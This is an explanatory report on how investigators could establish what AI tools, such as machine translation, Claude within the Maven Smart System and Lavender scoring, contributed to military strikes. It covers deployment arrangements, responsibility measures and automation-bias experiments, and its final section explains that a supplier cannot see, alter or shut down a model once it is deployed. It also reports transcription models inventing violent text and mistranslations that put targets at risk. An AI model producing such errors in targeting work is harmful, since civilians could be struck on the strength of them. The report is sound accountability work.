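# Verifying what AI tools did in military operations when the customer runs them

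## What the AI tools do and who runs them

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence to turn recorded speech, text and imagery into information their staff can act on, including what to attack. They buy much of it from commercial companies. Microsoft has sold translation and cloud storage to the Israeli military, and US forces have reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in operations in Venezuela and Iran. (A language model is a program that has learned to read and write text from very large amounts of it.) Often the company cannot see how the military uses its product, because the military runs it on its own computers or on a network with no outside connection. Verification here means establishing from evidence what a tool did in a particular operation. The problem drew wide attention after a US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026.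 Critics were quick to blame AI, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

Several parties may each hold part of the evidence of what an AI tool did. A supplier is any company that makes, hosts or sells the AI system, and the developer is the company that made the model itself. An integrator is a contractor that builds a developer's model into a larger military system. The operator is the military or intelligence unit that uses the resulting system.

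### From intercepted speech to ranked targets

One model turns the speech in an intercepted phone call into text, and another translates the text into the analyst's language. *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) reports that the Israeli military uses Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to transcribe, translate and process material from mass surveillance, which it can then cross-check with its own in-house targeting systems. Every later step works from the text, so a transcription or translation mistake can affect all of them, and an analyst who does not speak the original language has little chance of noticing that a word is wrong.

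An agency with a very large store of transcripts and reports then has to find the few that matter. A language model lets an analyst ask for them in ordinary words and summarises the passages it finds. Albergotti says Claude does this in the US targeting system, scanning and summarising relevant documents. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also mentioned document synthesis, along with logistics and supply chains, to reporters for CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*. But a summary is new text that leaves things out, and a busy reader may never open the originals.

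Computer-vision software uses a different kind of model, which learns from labelled pictures to mark vehicles, buildings or people in satellite photographs and drone video. The argument for using it is mostly that there are too many images for people to review. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from a Washington research institute, quotes an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. According to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), the Pentagon's algorithms could reportedly recognise a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather in 2024, and 30 percent of the time in snow. CSIS reports large improvements since then in the wider system, but gives no comparable accuracy figure.

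Data fusion puts all of this on one map. Before it, analysts carried information between systems that could not exchange data, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Pentagon's main programme in this field, told an interviewer that staff spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Fusion saves that labour, but a single marker on a screen may now combine a radar return, a photograph and a translated call. Anyone who later wants to know what the AI contributed has to separate the sources behind it.

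Ranking comes last and can mean two things. Software may rank targets by importance, or it may rank the aircraft or weapons that could strike a target a person has already chosen, by distance, fuel and time. The public demonstrations that CSIS describes show software ranking weapons and aircraft. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can also generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. The distinction matters after a bad strike because a poor choice of aircraft does not explain why anyone attacked the target.

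### The targeting cycle

US forces follow a written procedure for choosing targets, and it helps in saying where a machine's output could have entered. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the work into six phases, some of which staff may carry out at the same time:

1. The commander sets objectives, priorities and rules on who may approve targets.
2. Staff develop possible targets and put them in order of priority.
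3. Staff compare the available weapons and other means with each target.
4. The commander decides and assigns forces.
5. Units plan the mission and carry it out.
6. Staff assess the damage and other effects.

Most of the records that bear on AI come from phase 2. When someone identifies a possible target, which the doctrine calls a target development nomination, staff should open an electronic target folder. This set of linked pages holds the intelligence, planning and legal information on that one person, object or place. Once the folder meets set standards, the target goes on a candidate list. The commander may ask intelligence agencies to vet the target, meaning to check that it is what the folder describes, but the doctrine advises against vetting every target because the agencies could not keep up. A board or similar body then validates the candidate by checking it against the commander's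 guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Validated targets go on a joint list, and the military's component commands nominate some of them again for a prioritised strike list. "Nomination" can therefore refer to two moments. The first, the formal proposal to consider something for attack, matters more for tracing AI output because the folder starts there.

Transcription, translation, search and image detection mostly feed phase 2, since they supply the intelligence in the folder. Software that ranks targets also belongs in phase 2. Software that matches weapons and aircraft to targets serves phases 3 and 4. Image analysis is used again in phase 6, where Klare describes the cycle restarting as the system reviews damage reports and produces new target lists within minutes.

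The file on a target is usually fuller when staff have more time to prepare it. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about in advance. Albergotti's sources say that the US has compiled lists of these targets over decades, and that military lawyers scrutinize them and people review them again in the last day or two before a strike. Dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. Staff then go through shorter steps (find, fix, track, target, engage), and under the doctrine they may describe the target in less detail before they strike. An investigator should therefore expect a thinner file when staff had the least time to question the software's output.

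In all of this, a person still makes the decision, at least on paper. Software that gathers data and suggests or ranks options for that person is a decision-support system. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) traces such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees, and warns that the way a system frames the options can weaken a user's own judgment. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that takes humans out of the loop entirely and automates both selecting and engaging targets. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, does not ban autonomous weapons in its directive on them. According to the Brennan Center, the directive requires senior officials to review whether a design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".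 An investigator would ask what an autonomous weapon selected, but with a decision-support system would have to find out how far it influenced the person who formally made the selection.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 programme to apply AI to drone video. Google worked on the project until 2018, when it withdrew after its employees protested, and Palantir took over soon afterwards. The name "Maven" still covers the wider programme, including its image-recognition models, so a report that "Maven" found something may refer to Palantir's system or to the wider programme.

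The user sees a map that draws on many data feeds. US Central Command's version had 179 in 2024, according to CSIS. Possible targets in live video appear inside yellow boxes. The user can select a target, compare the aircraft or other weapons within reach, order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system in exercises in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, the corps matched the output of the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in that cell. The comparison covers output in an exercise and does not measure how many of the targets were correct.

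Language models came later, and Claude was the one that Maven used. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, the layer that connects Maven to language models. Palantir's unpublished documentation, which CSIS reviewed, lists a tool for analysing uploaded documents, a tool that provides interactive assistants, and Maven Logic, which lets users build their own functions without writing code. With Maven Logic, two units could use the same model for quite different work, so a general description of the product would not show what the model does in each unit.

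Published accounts differ on Claude's part in targeting. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) calls Claude an apparent add-on that helps coordinate Maven's other models and does not directly recommend targets. It notes that Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than any language model. Klare credits Claude and Maven together with generating and ranking target lists. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and priorities. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "the system" is Maven with Claude inside it. If an officer asked Claude for a list that an older algorithm then ranked, each description would be partly true. Defense One's narrower account better fits what Albergotti's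 sources and Michael have described. None of these accounts is a record of a particular strike, and CBS News reported during the Iran campaign that the Pentagon had not said exactly how it was using the model.

The product has also kept changing. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to drop two limits on use, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and an appeals court upheld the decision in September 2026, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Michael told reporters that month that all Maven work had moved off Claude months earlier, and that users had since tried OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Maven is also now used well beyond targeting. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push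 AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every regional command already used it by March 2026, and Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) lists logistics, readiness and budgeting among its functions. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). A question about Maven's language model therefore needs to specify both the date and the task.

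### Four ways of running a model

Who can answer questions about a model depends largely on whose computers run it. In the simplest arrangement, the military uses the supplier's public service, as a business would. The operator sends a prompt (text, audio or other input) to the supplier's data centre, which returns the output. The Israeli military's use of Azure translation appears to fit this arrangement.

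In a government cloud region, a cloud company runs separate data centres, or a separate part of its data centres, for government customers under stricter access rules. If the cloud company did not make the model, the developer is one step further from the records. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal for unclassified work resembles this arrangement for its users, because the department provides the portal and outside companies provide the models. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there in August 2026.

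Maven uses a third arrangement, an isolated network with no connection to the internet or to the supplier. The developer reaches it only through an integrator. Claude ran inside Palantir's software on classified systems, so prompts went to a copy of the model there rather than to Anthropic's ordinary service.

Finally, the operator can download the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run the model on its own machines. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) describes an offline system that retrieves passages of doctrine for image analysts in the Brazilian Air Force and leaves the final decision to the analyst. The system's requirements include traceability to sources, but another operator running a local model could choose to leave that out.

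| Arrangement | Prompts and outputs | Metering data | Approval records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's public service | On the supplier's servers, though the contract may bar staff from reading or keeping them | Supplier | Military |
| Government cloud region | On the cloud company's servers, under the government's account | Cloud company | Military |
| Isolated network through an integrator | Government and integrator | Government and integrator; the developer sees what they pass on | Military |
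| Downloaded weights | Operator, if it keeps them | Nobody, unless the operator records its own use | Military |

Metering data records how much storage, computing or AI service a customer used, which the supplier needs for billing. Approval records are the target folder, the validation board's papers and the commander's decision. Suppliers have confirmed little of this division in public. Most of it is an inference from where the computing happens, and a contract could change the details. Microsoft has confirmed one part, since Biesecker and colleagues report its admission that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers or devices. The right-hand column is the same in every row, so even a supplier with complete records of every prompt would not hold the file that shows what the commander approved, or why.

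### Five questions about one operation

"Did the military use AI in this strike?" sounds like one question. It is better to treat it as five:

1. Was the tool available to the people who worked on the target?
2. Did any of them use it in this operation?
3. For which task did they use it?
4. Did its output enter the target file?
5. Did that output change the decision?

In an invented case, an intelligence unit records a phone call in which a man says that a delivery of pipes will reach a workshop that night. The word he uses can also mean tubes, and the translation model writes "launch tubes". The next morning an analyst asks a language model to summarize what the week's intercepts contain about rocket parts, and the summary mentions the workshop. The analyst nominates the workshop as a target, copies a sentence of the summary into the target's folder and adds a satellite image of a long vehicle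 under a roof. A board validates the target, the commander approves it, and an aircraft destroys the building.

A contract or a list of user accounts can show that the tools were available and sometimes identify the model. In February 2026 Claude was the only AI model in the US military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), so a language model on such a network at that time was almost certainly Claude. This inference no longer works when several suppliers have models on the network. A unit's statement that it had no AI tool also doesn't rule out that one was used. If another agency used a model to translate the call and passed on only the English text, the unit that nominated the workshop might truthfully report that it had no translation model.

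Metering data could show that someone used the translation service that night, but it would probably show many requests, and the total wouldn't identify this call. Press reports can similarly establish that a tool was used somewhere in a campaign. Two sources confirmed to CBS News that US forces used Claude in the attack on Iran, but this doesn't show whether anyone used it on a given target.

An investigator needs the prompt, or at least a record of which function the analyst opened, to learn what the task was. Without either, the investigator couldn't tell whether an entry in a usage log was a search for rocket parts or a request to tidy up a supply report. The workshop case also involves two tasks, translation and summary, perhaps done by models from two suppliers. Because the error began in the translation, the log of the language model that wrote the summary would contain an accurate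 summary of a mistranslated text, and that model's supplier could say with some justification that it had worked as intended.

The fourth question is easy to answer from the target folder if the analyst copied the sentence word for word, since anyone can compare it with the saved output. But the analyst might have reworded the sentence, mentioned it in a meeting, or cited the recording of the call as the source without saying that a machine had translated it. The folder would then contain the substance of the AI's output, with nothing to show that it came from an AI.

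The fifth question is why people made the decisions they did. The commander may have approved the strike because of the launch tubes. Or the vehicle under the roof may have already persuaded everyone, and the analyst might have nominated the workshop that morning even without the call. The folder would contain the same sentence and photograph in either case.

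## Why the AI's contribution to a targeting decision is hard to isolate

In November 2023 an Israeli airstrike hit a car in southern Lebanon and killed three girls and their grandmother. The girls' mother, Hoda Hijazi, was driving and survived. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that AI had helped pinpoint every target in the previous three years. In this case, the officer said, AI had probably pinpointed a house, and other intelligence could have placed a person there. At some point a car left the house, and people in the target room would have decided to strike. The mistake could have happened at any step. The military might have picked the wrong house because of old information, or it might have hit the wrong car. A military spokesperson denied that AI played any part during the strike itself but would not say whether it had helped select the target.

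The officer and the spokesperson may both be right, since software could have picked out the house days earlier, with nobody using an AI tool while the aircraft was overhead. Even then, the public wouldn't know whether the software had anything to do with the deaths. The news agency's sources said it is extremely hard to tell when AI enabled an error, because militaries use it alongside so many other kinds of intelligence.

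### Several systems, one file

When people reword a machine's output, they tend to make it sound more certain at each step. In the invented workshop case, the man spoke of pipes, but in the translation he mentions launch tubes. The analyst then writes that he discussed a delivery of launch tubes, and the board reads that the building is an "assessed rocket workshop". Nobody has lied. The analyst did make an assessment, and it would be true to say that a human judged the building to be a target, even though the only evidence of rockets is one word that a model got wrong.

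The same output can also reach a file by two routes. Lavender, a system the Israeli military developed, scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. An officer who used it told the Associated Press that the score draws on intercepted calls and on information such as family ties. Suppose a mistranslated call raises a man's score from 40 to 70. An analyst who sees the score looks for supporting evidence and opens the transcript of that call. The high score and the incriminating transcript then look like separate pieces of evidence, though both result from the same mistranslation. If an investigator removed the transcript to test whether the case depended on it, the high score would remain, and the translation would seem to have made no difference.

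A tool can also contribute by leaving something out. Perhaps the man with the pipes rang someone an hour later to complain about a blocked drain, and the search software listed that call fortieth, below the point where the analyst stopped reading. The target folder would not mention the call. To find such an omission, an investigator would need the full list of results and some idea of how far down the analyst read.

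### Supplying part of the case and deciding it

The workshop's file contained a translated call and a photograph of a long vehicle under a roof. Lawyers often ask whether an outcome would have happened "but for" some factor. If the commander would have refused to strike on the photograph alone, the call passes this test, and the translation was decisive. But if either item would have been enough, removing just one would not have prevented the strike. By the but-for test, neither item then caused the strike, which is absurd if the commander had no other reason for it.

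Proving that an AI tool supplied part of the case for a strike takes different evidence from proving that the strike would not have happened without it. The target folder might be enough to prove that the tool contributed, but proving that its contribution was decisive requires establishing what the commander would have done with a folder that lacked the tool's input.

Some models assign partial responsibility. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes an earlier "pivotality" model, which gives each contributor a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this contributor made the difference. If the call alone decided the matter, N is 0 and its responsibility is 1. If the photograph would also have been enough, the photograph would have to be removed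 before the call made the difference, so N is 1 and the call's responsibility is 1/2. With a third sufficient item, it is 1/3. This improves on the but-for test, which gives a contributor zero responsibility when other evidence would have been enough without it. But it still requires knowing how the commander would have reacted to each version of the file. Douer and Meyer also object that the model does not account for chance, and that people and machines mostly do interdependent work and seldom act as full substitutes for each other.

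The words "without it" are also ambiguous. Without the translation model, an Arabic-speaking linguist might have translated the call correctly, or nobody might have listened to it because there were too many calls. The workshop probably survives in both cases, but only the comparison with a linguist bears on the model's accuracy. The other comparison is about how many calls the military can process. Tal Mimran, who spent ten years as a reserve legal officer in the Israeli military, told the Associated Press that reviewing and approving one airstrike used to take a team of up to 20 people a day or more, and that with AI systems the military approves hundreds a week. If so, AI may well determine how many places the military attacks, even if a careful board would have been persuaded by every file.

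### Why translation is more than clerical work

Translation software can affect a decision to attack, even though translation sounds like office work. In an example with invented figures, an agency intercepts 100,000 calls, of which 100 are incriminating. Software translates them all and flags the suspicious ones. It catches 90 of the 100 incriminating calls and wrongly flags 999 of the other 99,900, or 1 percent.

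| | Incriminating | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The software correctly leaves 99 percent of innocent calls unflagged. But innocent calls are so much more common than incriminating ones that only 90 of the 1,089 flagged calls, or about 8 percent, are incriminating.

If Arabic-speaking officers then review every flagged call, keep all 90 incriminating ones and discard 95 percent of the mistakes, about 50 innocent calls remain on the list. If they discard only 80 percent, about 200 remain, and more than two thirds of the list is wrong. The officers' review matters a great deal, but they see only the 1,089 calls that the software flagged. The agency could truthfully say that a person approved every name and that the software "only translated and sorted", although the software had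 already excluded almost 99 percent of the calls from review and had flagged every innocent call left on the list.

A model's translation errors also tend to repeat. If it has learned the wrong sense of a common word, it may get that word wrong in every call where it appears, whereas a linguist who mishears a word gets one call wrong. So it matters exactly what a supplier's translation service did. Biesecker and colleagues report that, in the Israeli case, Microsoft declined to answer questions about how its models helped translate, sort and analyse the intelligence behind airstrikes.

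### How often the words come out wrong

Researchers usually measure transcription accuracy by word error rate. They count the words that the software replaced, dropped or added, and divide by the number of words in a correct transcript. The rate can exceed 100 percent if the software adds enough words.

Arabic is hard to transcribe automatically because people write and broadcast in Modern Standard Arabic but talk on the phone in dialects. In *Arab Voices*, Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with downloadable weights on standard Arabic and 14 dialects, without extra training. The table gives some of their word error rates, with a separate column for the large version of Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model.

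| Variety | Best of the 14 models | Whisper (large-v3) |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic | 10% | 16% |
| Levantine | 24% | 33% |
| Egyptian | 35% | 36% |
| Mesopotamian (Iraq) | 71% | 120% |

The Levantine group includes Palestinian and Lebanese speech, so the best model got roughly one word in four wrong on the Arabic that matters most for Gaza and Lebanon. Group averages can also hide large differences between dialects. *Almieyar* (2026), which tested 12 systems on speech from people describing pictures in their own dialects, found gaps of up to 12.8 percentage points between dialects within the Gulf group. The lowest Levantine error rate in the test was 33.6 percent, from OpenAI's GPT-4o-transcribe, and the next lowest was 45.3 percent.

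Newer systems may do better. *Sada-ASR* (2026) compares an Arabic recogniser for voice agents with eleven other systems on 120 hours of speech and reports that it had the lowest error rates overall. One competitor still had a lower error rate on Lebanese, mostly because the new recogniser writes Lebanese words in their standard Arabic forms. All of these figures need careful reading, because a standard spelling of a dialect word counts as an error even though a reader may understand it. A 30 percent error rate therefore doesn't mean that 30 percent of the meaning is lost. A transcript with a very low error rate can also still contain a wrong word that leads to someone being killed.

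None of these tests used intercepted calls, and they provide little evidence about the effect of noise. Sullivan and colleagues ran software that scores recordings for noise and clarity, but the scores did not consistently match what a human listener heard. Their results therefore can't separate the effects of a bad line and an unfamiliar dialect. All three tests also stop at the transcript, so they don't measure the errors that translation into Hebrew or English adds.

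*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) notes that OpenAI has acknowledged that its transcription model, Whisper, can make up text that no one said, including violent rhetoric. For an intelligence agency, invented speech is probably worse than misheard speech, because software that searches for violent language would flag the invented passages. The company data that the reporters saw showed heavy Israeli use of transcription, translation and OpenAI models, but did not specify which OpenAI models, so we don't know whether they included Whisper.

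The evidence of errors in actual Israeli use comes from a few officers. One told the Associated Press that he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. In one case, the Arabic word for the grip on a grenade launcher's tube was the same as the word for "payment". The translation used the wrong meaning, and the person checking it missed the error at first, but the officer happened to be there and caught it. People who were talking about payments could otherwise have ended up on target lists.

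In his other example, which did not involve translation, several people's profiles had an attached spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic. The system treated the people named in it as potential militants, but the spreadsheet was an exam list of at least 1,000 high school students. It was the only incriminating item in those profiles.

The military requires an Arabic-speaking officer to review any translated call used to identify a target. Someone reviewed the translation in the "payment" case, so the rule alone did not prevent the error. Listening to the original audio is an extra step. Two anecdotes can't establish an error rate. They are also a skewed sample, because an officer can only describe mistakes that somebody noticed, and an unnoticed mistake would leave a file that looks in order.

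### Measuring the human's share

Suppose that an investigator had complete records of what the software recommended and what people did, over thousands of cases. Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, offer a way to calculate how much the people contributed. Their measure uses entropy, which is a number for how uncertain something is. For an action Z with several possible values, each with probability p, the entropy in bits is

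H(Z) = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has 0. Human responsibility is then the share of the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know everything the machine did:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Here Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selects. For a system that only labels things as targets or non-targets, the formula simplifies to H(Z | Y) / H(Z), where Y is the label. The result ranges from 0, when the machine's output fully predicts the action and the person added nothing, to 1, when the output gives no information about the action.

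Take a machine that flags half of all cases, and an officer who agrees with it 95 percent of the time, whether or not it raises a flag. The officer attacks in half of the cases, so before we know anything the uncertainty is 1 bit. Once we know the flag, it is

−(0.95 log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits

The officer's responsibility is therefore 0.29. The officer overruled the machine in only 5 percent of cases, so this figure is not the share of strikes the officer decided. It would fall to 0.08 if the officer agreed with the machine 99 percent of the time, and rise to 0.72 at 80 percent agreement.

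Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simulated weapon that classifies targets and leaves the final decision to a person. They assumed an ideally rational operator who knows how good the machine is. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at distinguishing targets from other objects, the operator's responsibility fell below 20 percent, even though the operator could override every recommendation. They conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading. These results are calculated, but in the pair's laboratory experiments, reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), the calculated value predicted both how much people contributed and how responsible they felt.

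The number has serious gaps as evidence about a targeting unit, though. It measures how closely officers' actions followed the machine's output in the past, but not why. Two officers who agree with the machine 95 percent of the time would both score 0.29, even if one clicks "approve" without reading and the other listens to every recording, checks every photograph, and agrees because the machine is usually right. If the machine started making mistakes, only the careful officer would catch many of them.

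The model can also credit the human with a contribution they didn't make, because it attributes all leftover uncertainty to them. An officer who rejects one recommendation in twenty at random also scores 0.29. An officer who, in 95 percent of cases, does the opposite of what the machine recommends would get the same score.

The result also depends on which machines the investigator counts. Knowing more variables can never increase the average uncertainty, so leaving a machine out of the formula either raises the human's apparent share or leaves it unchanged. Suppose the officer disagreed in 5 percent of cases, and these were exactly the cases where the translation software had marked its own text as doubtful. An investigator who knew only the flags would calculate the officer's share as 0.29. With the translation software's warnings as well, the investigator could predict every action, and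 the share would be 0. Investigators who leave out translation because they consider it clerical will therefore tend to overestimate how much the humans decided.

Finally, the formula assumes that the people and the system behave consistently over time. Units at war get new software, staff and orders. Douer and Meyer themselves advise caution with values from systems that change.

### Experiments on automation bias

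Experiments can show whether people change their minds because of a machine, which usage records can't. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

The largest study in a security setting, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether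 the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

In Horowitz and Kahn's study of ordinary members of the public, participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But switching isn't an error in itself, since someone who drops a wrong answer for a right one has used the advice well.

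In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had also been to university and were 25 or younger. This time they analysed right and wrong advice separately, and only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide.

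| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all counted trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of all counted trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of wrong-advice trials, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The bottom row is the more useful measure of automation bias because it excludes trials with no wrong advice to follow. It also adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make an error by following the AI. They switched more often when the researchers described the source as thoroughly tested (8.5 percent of cases) than when it was still in testing (4.6 percent). Both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice.

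This is encouraging for armies, but the evidence is limited. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were volunteers from one course, and none was a working intelligence analyst. The study also couldn't test errors of omission, where someone overlooks a threat because the machine raised no alarm.

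The biggest difference from real targeting work is that the cadets could see the aircraft.

 

An analyst reading a Hebrew or English translation of an Arabic call often has nothing like the picture and the guide. This is closer to the harder rounds, which the researchers excluded from this comparison because participants could not verify the advice.

In research outside the military, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their own jobs, so we shouldn't assume that trained officers approve whatever a screen shows them.

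Working conditions may still push reviewers to rely too much on the AI. The officer who caught the exam list worried that colleagues, some of them under 20, would jump to conclusions under pressure to find targets quickly. Insiders have said that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), but Kahn and colleagues think these accounts are probably wrong. In a Democracy Now! interview, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute disputed the assurance that a human will correct the AI's mistakes. Better software might not help. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of over-reliance when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

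A bad strike can also happen because people ignored a machine's correct output. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. An investigator who finds from the records that AI was used in a bad strike therefore can't assume that its output supported the strike.

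### From averages to one strike

Suppose an officer approved a strike on the wrong building after software recommended it. We can't tell from the cadet study whether the software changed the officer's mind. The study's 8.3 percent figure is an average over many people and many pictures of aircraft. More importantly, the researchers could see who switched because they made every participant commit to an answer before showing the advice. Officers in an operation usually see the machine's output first, or along with everything else, and nobody records what they would have thought without it.

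Even perfect averages from the officer's own unit would not show whether the tool made the difference in a particular strike. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a unit hits the wrong target in 20 of every 1,000 strikes without an AI tool and in 30 of every 1,000 with it. The tool has made things worse. If it never prevents a mistake, it is responsible for 10 of the 30, and the chance that it caused any particular one is one in three. But the same totals could also arise if the tool prevented all 20 of the old mistakes and introduced 30 new ones, in which case it is responsible for all 30.

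Douer and Meyer (2023) explain in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* that in ordinary civil claims, a cause counts as proved once it is more likely than not, and damages are all or nothing. If a tool caused 10 of 30 mistakes but no one can tell which 10, there is a one-in-three chance that it caused any given mistake, so all 30 claims against its maker would fail.

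In the same paper, Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the entropy measure can't be applied to a single past event, because one event has no distribution to calculate from. They propose two other measures for such events. One compares what the person should have believed with what the machine's information alone, or the person's own information alone, would have supported. The other assesses how reasonable the action was given everything the person knew.

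In one example, a warning system reports a signal. Based on that report alone, the probability that the signal is real is 72 percent. Based on the operator's own observation alone, it is 1 percent. Combining the two properly gives 8 percent, with the operator contributing 79 percent of the information behind the decision. The operator ignores the warning, and the signal turns out to be real. The decision was still reasonable, because the combined evidence gave only an 8 percent chance of a real signal.

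To do this calculation for an airstrike, an investigator would need to know what the officer had seen and heard before approving the strike, how reliable the software was, and how bad the officer considered missing a target compared with hitting the wrong one. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that observers usually see only the action.

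## What suppliers can see after a government deploys the model

Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon shows how much a supplier could tell an investigator about what an officer had read before approving a strike. The company sued in March 2026 over its blacklisting, and to show that it couldn't sabotage military operations, it had to explain what it can do with a model once the military has it. Judge Rita Lin summarized the explanation in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026). Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model. A monitor on the military version of Claude gives prompts risk scores, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. It also has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. The government offered no evidence against any of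 this.

### The fight over "any lawful use"

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Those partners accepted a looser usage policy than the public one. By January 2026 the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

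In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department of War discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his staff to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing law. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses", and it refused on 26 February.

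President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which lets the department exclude it from supplying sensitive department systems. Hegseth issued the designation under two laws, and in early March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. Judge Lin blocked one designation on 26 March. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused to suspend the other while it heard the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

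Even if the department had accepted both prohibitions, Anthropic would not have seen what analysts typed, since the dispute was not about access to prompts. One proposal might have given it limited visibility. Emil Michael told the court that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. Those calls would have given Anthropic a record of some unusual requests, but only those the department chose to call about. Michael said this would give Anthropic an approval role in operational decisions. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

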